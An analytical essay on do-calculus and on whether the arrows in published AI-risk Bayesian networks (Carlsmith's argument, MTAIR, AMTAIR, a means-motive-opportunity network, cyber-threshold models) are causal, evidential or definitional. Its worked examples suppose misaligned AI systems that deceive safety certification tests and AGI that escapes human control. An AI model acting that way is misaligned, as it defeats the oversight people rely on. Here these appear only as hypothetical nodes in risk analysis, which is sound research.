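Pearl introduced do-calculus in 1995. It is a set of rules for rewriting a probability that contains a do(), such as P(catastrophe | do(treaty)), until only ordinary probabilities are left. Researchers can estimate those without carrying out the intervention.

Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, states the rules for any separate sets of variables X, Y, Z and W. Someone has already set X and observed W, though either can be empty. Each rule allows one kind of rewriting, provided that Y and Z are independent given X and W once certain arrows have gone from the graph:

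| Rule | What it allows | Equation | Arrows to cut before checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignoring an observation | P(y \| do(x), z, w) = P(y \| do(x), w) | Those into X |
| 2 | Treating an action as an observation | P(y \| do(x), do(z), w) = P(y \| do(x), z, w) | Those into X and out of Z |
| 3 | Ignoring an action | P(y \| do(x), do(z), w) = P(y \| do(x), w) | Those into X, and into any part of Z from which no path of arrows then leads to W |

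The barometer can illustrate all three rules. In the graph where air pressure influences both the storm and the reading, pushing the needle to "low" cuts the arrow into the barometer and leaves it unconnected to the storm. Rule 3 then allows us to ignore the push, so the probability of a storm is still 0.3. If someone could lower the air pressure, rule 2 would allow us to treat this as if they had observed low pressure, which gives a storm probability of 0.72. Rule 1 would then allow us to ignore the barometer reading.

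If the graph has only a single arrow, from the barometer to the storm, cutting that arrow leaves the two unconnected. By rule 2, P(storm | do(low reading)) then equals P(storm | low reading), which is 0.66. The derivation is valid, but the answer is wrong because the barometer reading doesn't cause the storm.

### When do-calculus is needed

The truncated factorisation gives the effect of every intervention in a causal graph if every probability table is complete and no common cause is hidden. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) states this as a theorem. Citing do-calculus for such a graph adds no causal information, because all of that information comes from the earlier decision to treat the arrows as causal.

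Do-calculus becomes useful when a common cause is hidden. In the treaty example, suppose nobody can measure the common cause, the difficulty of alignment, and we know only that the risk is 26% with a treaty and 14% without one. The rules then can't remove the do() from P(catastrophe | do(treaty)). *External Validity* (2015) explains that mathematicians have proved that, in such cases, no formula can calculate this probability from the observed ones. Bareinboim and colleagues give two sets of mechanisms that fit a graph of this kind and produce identical observations, but an action leads to the outcome with probability 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other.

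More observations can help. Suppose the treaty affects the risk only by halting large training runs, which happens 60% of the time with a treaty and 10% of the time without one. The following risks are consistent with the earlier numbers:

| | Treaty | No treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Training halts | 18.9% | 6.9% |
| Training continues | 36.3% | 14.4% |

The rules now produce a formula called the front-door adjustment. It first works out the risk if someone imposed a halt, by averaging the top row according to how common treaties are (35% and 65%). This gives 11.1%. The bottom row gives 22.1% if someone prevented a halt. The risk if governments sign the treaty regardless of the danger is therefore:

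0.6 × 11.1% + 0.4 × 22.1% = 15.5%

Without a treaty, it is 0.1 × 11.1% + 0.9 × 22.1% = 21%. These are the correct causal answers, although every input was a conditional probability and nobody measured how hard alignment is.

Forecasters could in principle supply those inputs, but the formula also requires certain arrows to be absent from the graph. The treaty must affect the risk only by halting training, and the difficulty of alignment must affect halts only through the treaty. Governments frightened by the difficulty of alignment would probably enforce a treaty more strictly, so I don't expect the second condition to hold in practice.

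### Why probabilities cannot supply the arrows

Bareinboim and colleagues divide questions into three levels: seeing (what to believe after an observation), doing (the effects of interventions) and imagining (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). By their causal hierarchy theorem, the answers at one level almost never determine all the answers at the next. "Almost never" here means that a complete set of mechanisms drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

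*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) argues that observed probabilities never determine every effect of intervening unless we add assumptions.

In the worst case, a complete description of the probabilities can reveal very little about the effects of actions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models in which a fixed number of bits is enough to answer every question about observations, however many variables there are. The number of bits needed to answer questions about interventions grows with the square of the number of variables.

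The theorem applies to credences as well as to frequencies, because a full set of credences in the claims of a risk graph is also a set of joint probabilities. Causal inference is still possible, but someone has to supply causal knowledge. People who write about AI risk usually have causal beliefs as well as credences, so the important question is whether those beliefs are in the text and are kept when it is converted into a graph.

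A causal graph still wouldn't support every kind of "counterfactual exploration". Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a patient who took a treatment and died. They describe two models that make the same predictions for all observations and interventions, but in one the patient would have died anyway, and in the other the patient would have survived without the treatment. A causal graph of AI risk could therefore be good enough to estimate how many accidents a law would prevent, but not to determine whether the law would have prevented a particular accident.

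### Nodes that nobody can set

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, on which causal claims are claims about what happens under interventions. An arrow is causal in this sense only if something would count as changing the variable it starts from. It is hard to say what that would be for many of the nodes in AI risk graphs.

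No law or research grant corresponds to setting "Alignment is hard" to false, for instance. In the treaty example, the truncated factorisation still gives a 1.9% risk of catastrophe for that intervention. Learning that the claim is false gives the same risk, because nothing in the graph influences the claim. That figure is a sensible guide to how worried to be if alignment turns out to be easy.

An intervention can be impossible in practice and still make sense. Nobody can move the moon, but we can use physics to predict how the tides would change if it were further away. Similarly, we can imagine training methods that shape an AI system's goals more reliably than the real ones do, and ask what would follow.

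Mathematical claims are harder to handle. Suppose a graph has a node for "no efficient test can detect every hidden goal", stated precisely enough for someone to prove it. If the claim is true, no intervention can coherently make it false while leaving the rest of mathematics alone. A proof would change a person's credence in the claim and perhaps what developers do, so the graph needs a separate node for whether developers know of a proof, and that is the node to intervene on. Defined terms need similar care, since nobody can change whether something is an APS system without changing one of the properties that define the term.

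### One node, several possible interventions

Other nodes are too vague for an intervention on them to have a single meaning. Epidemiologists have argued about whether one can ask how obesity affects length of life. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that Pearl thinks the effect can be inferred, but the book itself calls the intervention ill-defined. People can lower their body mass index through diet, exercise or surgery, and these can have quite different effects on survival. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán has long stressed the need for well-defined interventions, and *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?* (2019) examines this problem for obesity and cancer.

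"Competition between AI developers is low" is just as ambiguous. Competition could be low because developers have agreed to slow down, or because one of them is far ahead of the others. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% after an agreement, 15% if one developer dominates and 12% if competition is intense. If agreements account for a fifth of the cases of low competition, the average risk in those cases is 13%. In a graph with a single node for competition, reducing competition would therefore appear to raise the risk slightly, from 12% to 13%. A government able to arrange an agreement would be wrong to rely on that result, because the agreement would cut the risk from 12% to 5%.

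The 13% can still have a causal meaning. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) describes a theory for treatments that come in several versions. Under this theory, if there are no hidden common causes, the 13% is the risk when someone lowers competition by a method chosen at random, with a one in five chance that the method is an agreement. But *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) points out that this interpretation applies only where the versions occur in the same proportions as in the original data. New laws will rarely meet this condition, because legislators choose the method.

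One reply is that the graph should include the different versions of a treatment. *Regression and Causality* (2020) explains that researchers usually have to assume "consistency", meaning that a person's outcome under a treatment is the same whether they happened to receive it or were assigned it. If the graph already separates these versions, consistency follows as a theorem. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* likewise argues that multiple versions are a reason to ask a more precise question rather than abandon the important one.

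This reply seems right to the extent that people can specify the versions. *Regression and Causality* notes that randomised trials suffer less from the problem because their protocols describe the treatment exactly, and a draft law can describe a policy in a similar way. But when a graph is drawn from an argument, the author may never have distinguished the versions, so whoever splits the node has to invent the new probabilities.

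### How AMTAIR turns prose into a network

Valentin Meyer's 2025 master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents AMTAIR, a program that uses language models to convert texts into Bayesian networks. AMTAIR grew out of MTAIR, whose team built its model by hand. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, formalising one argument by hand took an estimated 200 to 400 hours of expert work.

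AMTAIR first has a language model turn the text into an argument map, a diagram of which claims support or attack which others. The map is written in a notation called ArgDown, in which indented lines under a claim normally support it if they start with a plus sign and attack it if they start with a minus sign. In Meyer's version, a plus sign instead means "caused by". The program then generates questions about the probabilities, and a language model answers them using the author's figures where there are any.

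Changing the meaning of the plus sign is safe only if the supporting claims are also causes. An ordinary argument map of Carlsmith's report could list the boat-racing program under the claim that alignment is difficult. If the plus sign means "caused by", the map implies that the boat-racing program made alignment difficult. The code in *AMTAIR*, the thesis chapter on the software's design, also treats a line with a minus sign as a cause. This is reasonable for something that lowers the risk, but not for an objection that only gives a reason to doubt it.

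The language model's instructions are to look for causal language, including the phrase "depends on". That phrase can also introduce a definition or a value judgement, as in "whether disempowerment is a catastrophe depends on what we value".

AMTAIR turned Carlsmith's report into a network with 23 nodes and 29 arrows. One arrow runs from the scale of AI power-seeking to human disempowerment. Disempowerment has a probability of 1 if the power-seeking reaches the relevant scale and 0 if it doesn't, so this arrow looks like a definition. The arrow from disempowerment to existential catastrophe is also largely a matter of definition.

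The numbers in the published extract conflict as well. It puts the probability of disempowerment at 20.8% and of catastrophe at 5%. It also puts the probability of catastrophe at 95% if disempowerment occurs and zero otherwise, which implies a 19.8% probability of catastrophe rather than 5%. The 20.8% matches the product of Carlsmith's first three premises, whereas his figure for disempowerment is 5.4%. Anyone testing a policy on this network would first have to decide which number to correct.

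### Testing a certification law

*AMTAIR* illustrates policy analysis with a law that requires developers to certify a system as safe before deploying it. The example starts with a 0.7 probability that developers deploy a misaligned system. With certification, this probability falls to between 0.1 and 0.2, and the risk of existential catastrophe falls from about 5% to about 1.2%.

The chapter attributes the 0.7 to Carlsmith, but none of his six premises has that probability. The footnotes to *Context and Theoretical Foundations* give a version of his argument that replaces the premise about incentives with one about deployment, which has a probability of 0.70. In the extracted network, 0.7 is the overall probability of deployment, which depends on incentives and deception but has no arrow from misalignment.

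If every route to catastrophe requires deploying a misaligned system, the total risk is 0.7 multiplied by the probability of everything else. For a total of 5%, that probability must be about 7.1%. Multiplying it by 0.1 and by 0.2 gives 0.7% and 1.4%, and the chapter's 1.2% lies between them.

Nothing here requires do-calculus. The law makes deployment less likely but doesn't fix whether developers deploy. Researchers call this a soft intervention, and in the graph it changes one probability table. The estimate is correct if the law leaves the 7.1% unchanged, an assumption called modularity.

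That assumption could fail because certification changes which misaligned systems reach the public. Suppose 20% of the misaligned systems that developers would deploy can deceive the tests, and these are four times as likely as the others to cause a catastrophe. If certification blocks all the others, deployment falls by 80%, from 0.7 to 0.14. Rescaling the product would reduce the risk from 5% to 1%. But the deceptive systems, which still get deployed, accounted for half of the original risk, so the risk would actually fall only to 2.5%.

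It could also fail because people respond to the law. Regulators and customers might monitor certified systems less closely. If this made a catastrophe 50% more likely after a misaligned system was deployed, a deployment probability of 0.15 would give a risk of 1.6% instead of 1.1%. But developers afraid of failing certification might work harder on alignment. If that halved the chance of a misaligned system, the risk would be about 0.5%. An analyst can represent any of these responses in a causal graph, but only by changing more than the deployment table.

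### Borrowing an effect from another industry

The chapter estimates the law's effect from similar regulations elsewhere, which it suggests might be 80–90% effective. Blocking that share of deployments would actually reduce the 0.7 to between 0.07 and 0.14. The larger question is whether a result from another industry applies to AI, and do-calculus could help answer it.

Pearl gives the example of a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New York's population is older, so applying the trial's average result there would be a mistake. If the cities differ only in age, the correct method is to weight each age group's effect by that group's share of New York's population. For more complicated differences, do-calculus can determine whether a result carries over and which measurements are needed.

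Suppose that certification stops 95% of dangerous products whose faults show up in tests, and 30% of those whose faults don't. If tests reveal the fault in 90% of dangerous aircraft designs, certification stops 88.5% of them. If tests reveal the problem in only 40% of misaligned AI systems, it stops 56%. The probability of deployment then falls from 0.7 to 0.31, and the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 2.2%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what an analyst would have to find out before applying the 80–90% figure to AI. The example also depends on certification working by the same mechanism in both industries, which needs separate evidence.

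### What AMTAIR ran

The certification example appears to be an illustration, not a result from the program. The chapter introduces it as a way a policy "might be evaluated" and describes what "an ideal implementation would support". The contents list of *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* shows only visualisation under "Analysis & Inference", a part of the program's notebook. The thesis's final chapter, *Conclusion*, describes the integration with existing governance frameworks as "more theoretical than practical".

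Meyer ran the extraction and displayed the resulting networks. In early attempts, the structure varied between runs, and several causal relationships pointed backwards, which could ruin an estimate of a policy's effect. He then extracted the structure and the probabilities in separate steps.

As a check, two people independently mapped a paper by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen on how near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. Each took four to six hours, compared with under two minutes for AMTAIR. They largely agreed about the structure, but their probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points. Their agreement is some evidence that readers can find the same structure in a text, but little evidence that the arrows are causal, because both used a format in which every arrow means "caused by".

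### When authors mean their arrows causally

AMTAIR's instructions tell the language model that expert texts contain implicit causal models, which it should reveal without improving. The best defence of this approach is that authors often do make causal claims. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, for example, discuss how AI could compromise political decision-making and so make nuclear conflict more likely. Carlsmith argues that profit and rivalry would lead some developers to deploy dangerous systems. Treating these claims only as evidence for one another would leave out much of what the authors meant.

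The causal hierarchy theorem rules out deriving the effects of interventions from probabilities alone, but a text can also supply causal claims, so the theorem doesn't prevent us from applying do-calculus to a graph drawn from an argument. A network that records those claims accurately can show what an author's beliefs imply about a policy, which is useful even if the beliefs are wrong. For example, if an author's claims imply that certification would remove three-quarters of the risk, but the author thinks it would achieve almost nothing, at least one of the claims needs to change.

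Labelling each arrow as causal or evidential would prevent some of AMTAIR's mistakes, but it wouldn't help with missing arrows. A network with 23 nodes can have at most 253 arrows, and the one from Carlsmith's report has 29. If it is a causal graph, each of the 224 missing arrows is also a causal claim, and authors rarely write such claims down. Carlsmith had no reason to discuss whether a certification law would make regulators less watchful, because he wasn't evaluating such a law.

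The three rules of do-calculus and the truncated factorisation both depend on these missing arrows. Before using an extracted network to evaluate a policy, an analyst could list the missing arrows that would change the answer most if added, and ask the author which should stay missing. For the certification law, the list would include an arrow from certification to later monitoring and one from a system's ability to deceive tests to the harm it does after deployment.

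## How published AI risk models describe and use their arrows

Researchers who build their own risk model, instead of extracting one from someone else's text, can decide what its arrows mean. Many describe the arrows one way and use them another. To find out whether this matters, readers can compare the description with the kinds of arrow in the model, and then with the conclusions the researchers draw from it.

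### Carlsmith's argument as an interactive calculator

In 2023 the MTAIR project published *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which presents an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument. The team built it in Analytica, and anyone can run it in a web browser. Users set a probability for each of his six premises with a slider, and the model multiplies the probabilities. Users can also load the estimates of researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. The reviewers' median probability of catastrophe was 9.15%.

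The model also includes the "outside view", which means judging a case by similar cases instead of by its details. One such argument is that humans displaced other species by being more intelligent, and that AI might do the same to humans. Others are based on the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe and of long-range forecasts. Users enter how much risk they think these arguments imply and how much weight to give them relative to the sliders. The final output is a single credence in catastrophe.

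The team describes the arrows in its diagram as "influences between variables". A solid arrow means that the model uses one number to calculate another. A dashed arrow marks something that is not used in the calculation but should affect the user's thinking. In this report's terms, the arrows from the sliders to their product are definitional, and the arrows from analogies and track records are evidential.

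An arrow runs from the disempowerment slider to the product, so moving the slider from 40% to 20% halves Carlsmith's 5%. That is the right response for someone who has become more optimistic about how humans would react. A policy that made the same change to this credence would halve the product only if it left the other five credences unchanged, and no arrows run between the sliders to show whether it would. Researchers who discussed the model at a later workshop wanted two changes that would make it more causal. They wanted to split the difficulty premise into how hard it is to build aligned systems and how likely developers are to build misaligned ones, and to show how detecting misalignment would affect deployment.

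The arrow from the outside view to the final credence causes a different problem, because it makes a policy look less effective the more the user trusts the outside view. Suppose the sliders give 5%, the outside view gives 20%, and a user averages them equally to get 12.5%. A policy that halves the sliders' number lowers the average to 11.25%, so it seems to remove only a tenth of the risk. If the user gives the sliders three times as much weight as the outside view, the same policy lowers the average from 8.75% to 6.9%, or by about a fifth. The policy's apparent effect depends on the weights because the 20% stays fixed. The average may be a sensible credence, but the change in it doesn't estimate what the policy would do. To estimate that, the user would have to leave out the outside view or ask how the policy would change that number too.

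One of the outside-view considerations is "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how much other people will do to prevent a disaster. The team traces it partly to confusing warnings with predictions. A warning describes what would happen if nobody acted, whereas a prediction has to account for what people will do, perhaps because of the warning. In the calculator, this consideration can only lower a credence. In a causal graph, arrows would run from the warning to people's response and from there to the outcome, and suppressing the warning could make catastrophe more likely.

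The team also warns against another confusion between beliefs and effects. Users can replace each probability with a range to show how unsure they are of it. As the ranges around Carlsmith's figures widen, the median result falls from 5% to about 0.75%. The team says this does not mean that research reducing the uncertainty would make catastrophe more likely, because the mean hardly changes. For example, two premises at 50% each multiply to 25%. If each could equally well be 10% or 90%, independently of the other, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is still 25%, and the mean is the number to use in a decision.

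The article lists "estimating the value of mitigation policies" among the advantages of such models. But none of the inputs it describes is a policy, so users have to work out a policy's effects elsewhere and then set the sliders to match. A commenter defended the model as one that runs through causal steps, each conditional on the previous one. But conditioning on an earlier claim doesn't make that claim a cause. A barometer reading, for example, helps predict a storm but doesn't cause it. The team's other main aim is to help people who disagree about AI understand each other, which the calculator can do without causal arrows.

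### A network with means, motive and opportunity

Another entrant in the 2022 essay contest on AI risk, an expert on modelling complex inference but not on AI, thought that multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises oversimplified the relations between the premises. The multiplication rule holds for any claims in any order, so the entrant was wrong to write that a chain of probabilities implies a single path of causes and effects. But Carlsmith's list does omit most of the probabilities, and the entrant's network supplies them.

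The network has 11 nodes and 18 arrows. It borrows the ideas of means, motive and opportunity from criminal law and applies them to artificial general intelligence (AGI). These are its central values for 2070:

| Node | Parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: building AGI is possible and affordable | None | 65% |
| Design: a viable AGI design exists | None | 65% |
| Opacity: users can't recognise the AGI's dangerous features | None | 50% |
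| Blindness: users don't understand the system they put it into | None | 40% |
| Vulnerability: that system offers ways to cause a catastrophe | None | 20% |
| Misaligned goals (motive) | Design, blindness | With a design, 80% if users are blind and 60% if not |
| Escape from control (opportunity) | Design, blindness | The same |
| Power to cause a catastrophe (means) | Design, vulnerability | 100% if both are true |
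| Incentive to build and deploy AGI | Opacity, goals, escape, power | From 1% to 80% |
| AGI built | Feasibility, design, incentive | With the first two, 95% with an incentive and 50% without |
| Catastrophe | Goals, escape, power, incentive, AGI built | If all the others are true, 95% with an incentive and 10% without |

The entrant introduces a Bayesian network as "an argument map with some maths underpinning it" but elsewhere says its arrows run from cause to effect. An argument map is different from a causal diagram, but most of the arrows are plausibly causal. The arrows into power, however, are close to definitional, because an AGI counts as having the power to cause a catastrophe when it has a viable design and the surrounding system offers a way to cause one.

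The entrant drew 10,000 sets of values for each year to allow for uncertainty. The resulting probability of catastrophe was 1.68% by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100. The central values alone give 1.6% for 2070, which is close enough that they can be used to test the arrows.

Three arrows run from misaligned goals, escape and power to the incentive. They represent people's reluctance to build something that they can see is dangerous. If people recognise that an AGI would have misaligned goals and escape control, the probability of an incentive falls to 1%. These arrows make observing the incentive different from changing it:

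| | Catastrophe after learning this | Catastrophe after a policy brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| There is an incentive | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| There is no incentive | 0.35% | 0.2% |

Learning that nobody wants to build AGI is reassuring, but it also suggests that people have noticed something dangerous about it. A subsidy large enough to guarantee an incentive would override people's reluctance, which is why it raises the risk to 3.6%. If the network were redrawn with the incentive as a root node and every joint probability unchanged, both columns would contain the first column's numbers. There would still be a reason to reject the subsidy, but the estimated added risk would be 0.6 percentage points instead of 2.

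Removing these arrows would change the advice. In the network as drawn, research that made every AGI's dangers visible would reduce the risk from 1.6% to 0.23%. If the incentive stayed at 80% whatever people saw, the same research would not reduce the risk. If rivalry kept the incentive at 40% even when people recognised that an AGI had misaligned goals and could escape control, the research would reduce the risk from 2.2% to 1.6%. The case for transparency therefore depends heavily on the 1%, but the entrant says the numbers in this table are speculative.

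Intervening on "AGI built" makes no sense because it removes the arrow from design, so the entrant was right to condition on it instead. The entrant puts the chance of catastrophe at 5.32% if someone has built AGI by 2070, and the central values give 4.9%. Applying the truncated factorisation to "AGI built" gives only 2.7%, because it leaves a 35% chance that the AGI has no viable design.

The entrant uses the network to make forecasts, and suggests using it to find which uncertainties matter most and which warning signs would probably come before a catastrophe. All three uses require only conditioning. The network also corrects a flaw in Carlsmith's product, which counts futures without strong incentives as safe. About 7.5% of the network's risk comes from futures in which somebody builds AGI even though there is no incentive.

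### A network for setting cyber-risk thresholds

Many AI companies have published thresholds for when a model's hacking abilities would require stronger safeguards, but these often rely on vague words such as "meaningful" or "significant". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to make the thresholds measurable. The inputs would include benchmark scores, incident reports, expert judgement and the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The output would be the probability that a risk is in a given category, such as "high" or "intolerable". Agreed rules would set the response at each level, such as closer monitoring or limits on deployment.

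Their case study is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or gain access to a computer. They cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in messages that an AI system had written and targeted automatically. The click rate was the same for messages from human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing messages. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. A small illustrative network combines factors such as "AI Linguistic Mastery" and "Technical Email Filtering" to give the probability that an employee opens a malicious email.

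Jackson and colleagues first describe the arrows as "probabilistic interactions and influences", and later write that the graph encodes causal relationships. They need the causal meaning because they want to ask which defensive measure would reduce risk the most. The arrows from writing ability and filtering to opened emails are plausibly causal. The arrows into the final risk category are definitional, since a risk is "intolerable" when the other variables reach certain levels. Moving the boundary would change the label without preventing any attacks. They accept that where to set the boundary is a question for society, not statistics.

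Even a causal arrow can lead to bad decisions if the network leaves out a common cause, as in the treaty example. Jackson and colleagues recommend using historical data, along with expert judgement, to fill in the tables. If the most heavily targeted companies are also the most likely to have strong filters, the data could show employees opening more malicious emails at companies with strong filters than at companies without them. The network would then wrongly imply that companies should remove their filters. Adding a node for how heavily attackers target a company, with arrows to both filtering and opened emails, would fix this.

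The proposed "what-if" analysis has a similar weakness. Users would enter a state for a node and see how the risk changes, but a Bayesian network normally conditions on the state entered. One of the paper's suggested nodes is the increase in phishing volume, which the availability of AI tools might influence. Suppose attackers have good AI tools with probability 0.5. If they have the tools, volume is high with probability 0.8 and employees open 40% of the malicious emails that reach them. If they don't, the figures are 0.2 and 10%. Entering "low volume" reduces the expected share of emails opened from 25% to 16%, because low volume suggests that attackers lack good tools. If the police reduced the volume by shutting down servers, the remaining emails would be as convincing as before, and the share would stay at 25%. To represent the police action, the software would have to remove the arrow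 into volume before setting volume to low.

The paper's sensitivity analysis is safer because it varies only root nodes, for which conditioning and intervening give the same result. That result is correct if the network meets Druzdzel and Simon's two conditions.

Jackson and colleagues suggest several ways to validate a finished network, such as checking its structure against known stages of cyberattacks and seeing whether it predicts later incidents. The structural check could catch a reversed arrow. But a network could predict incidents and still be wrong about the effects of defences, just as a barometer can predict storms without affecting them. Experiments that randomly assign a defence to companies or employees would provide a useful further check on the network's predictions.

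### General descriptions of the method

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* discusses Jackson and colleagues' proposal and calls their network a causal graph. It also lists as an advantage of Bayesian networks that they "make causal structure explicit". This is misleading as a general description, because the arrows in a Bayesian network need not be causal. The arrows in the paper's own example, a cyberattack in which later stages require earlier ones, are causal because of what we know about cyberattacks. A reader who took the quoted description literally might use any Bayesian network to compare policies, including the one with an arrow from the barometer to the storm.

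Murray and colleagues write that the arrows in their cyberattack models "represent conditional dependencies". This is true of every Bayesian network, and here it covers both the causal links between attack steps and the evidential arrows from benchmark scores. The wording is harmless for estimating total damage. But they also hope security teams will use the results to prioritise defences, and it is less helpful for that because it doesn't show which arrows a defence could act through.

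*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from SaferAI, defines scenario building as setting out the "causal steps" from a hazard to a harm. This definition is compatible with the earlier description if that description applies to the whole network and this definition only to the scenario inside it. Benchmark scores would then be evidence about the scenario, not steps in it. Drawing the arrows from benchmark scores in a different colour would make this clear.

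The phrase "conditional dependencies" also does not specify how much each step depends on the others. Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate each step's chance of success given only the step before it in the list. Multiplying these estimates gives the exact overall probability if reaching a step requires completing all the earlier ones, but they note that the list need not follow the order of the attack. In the earlier example of six premises at 60% with a hidden common factor, the true probability that all six hold is 27%. Conditioning each premise only on the one before gives 0.6 × 0.75⁵, or 14%. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by also conditioning each estimate on a benchmark score, since an AI system's general skill is one likely common factor.

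*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* is more critical of this kind of simplification, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. It recommends building several models with different assumptions, and considers it a good sign if they rank interventions in the same order, even when their estimates of total damage differ. Matching rankings are reassuring only if the models don't all contain the same mistake about causes. In the treaty example, every model that relied on conditional forecasts would rate the treaty as harmful.

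### Comparing the models

Builders who claim only to organise beliefs, such as Cottier and Shah or the Forecasting Research Institute, shouldn't be criticised for not modelling causes. In the table, every model is judged by whether its arrows support the use its builders made of it or proposed for it.

| Model | Stated meaning of the arrows or links | Kinds it contains | Use | Do the arrows support that use? |
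|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six premises | Each credence assumes the earlier premises | Causal, evidential and definitional | Estimating the probability of catastrophe | Yes |
| Cottier and Shah's map | Flows of evidence or soft relations | Mostly evidential, some causal | Showing disagreements | Yes |
| MTAIR | Information about one claim changes the estimate for another | Evidential, causal and definitional | Combining beliefs; estimating what an approach would achieve | Yes for beliefs; for approaches, only where the arrows are causal |
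| *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* | Influences between variables | Definitional and evidential | Comparing and combining views; valuing policies | Yes for views; no for policies, unless users supply the effects |
| Means, motive and opportunity network | Cause to effect, and an argument map | Mostly causal, some definitional | Forecasting; finding important uncertainties | Yes |
| Barrett and Baum's fault tree | Interventions that could affect parts of the tree | Causal, with logical gates | Showing where interventions could act | Yes, though it has no probabilities |
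| Murray and colleagues | Conditional dependencies | Causal between attack steps, evidential from benchmarks | Estimating damage from AI misuse; prioritising defences | Yes for damage; for defences, only those that act on a separate attack step |
| Conditional trees | Links that may or may not be causal | Mixed and unlabelled | Finding informative questions | Yes |
| Jackson and colleagues | Probabilistic influences, later causal relationships | Mostly causal, definitional at the threshold | Monitoring a threshold; choosing defences | Yes for monitoring; for defences, only if users intervene instead of conditioning |
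| AMTAIR | "Caused by" | Causal, evidential and definitional | Displaying arguments; testing policies | Yes for display; no for policies until someone checks the arrows |
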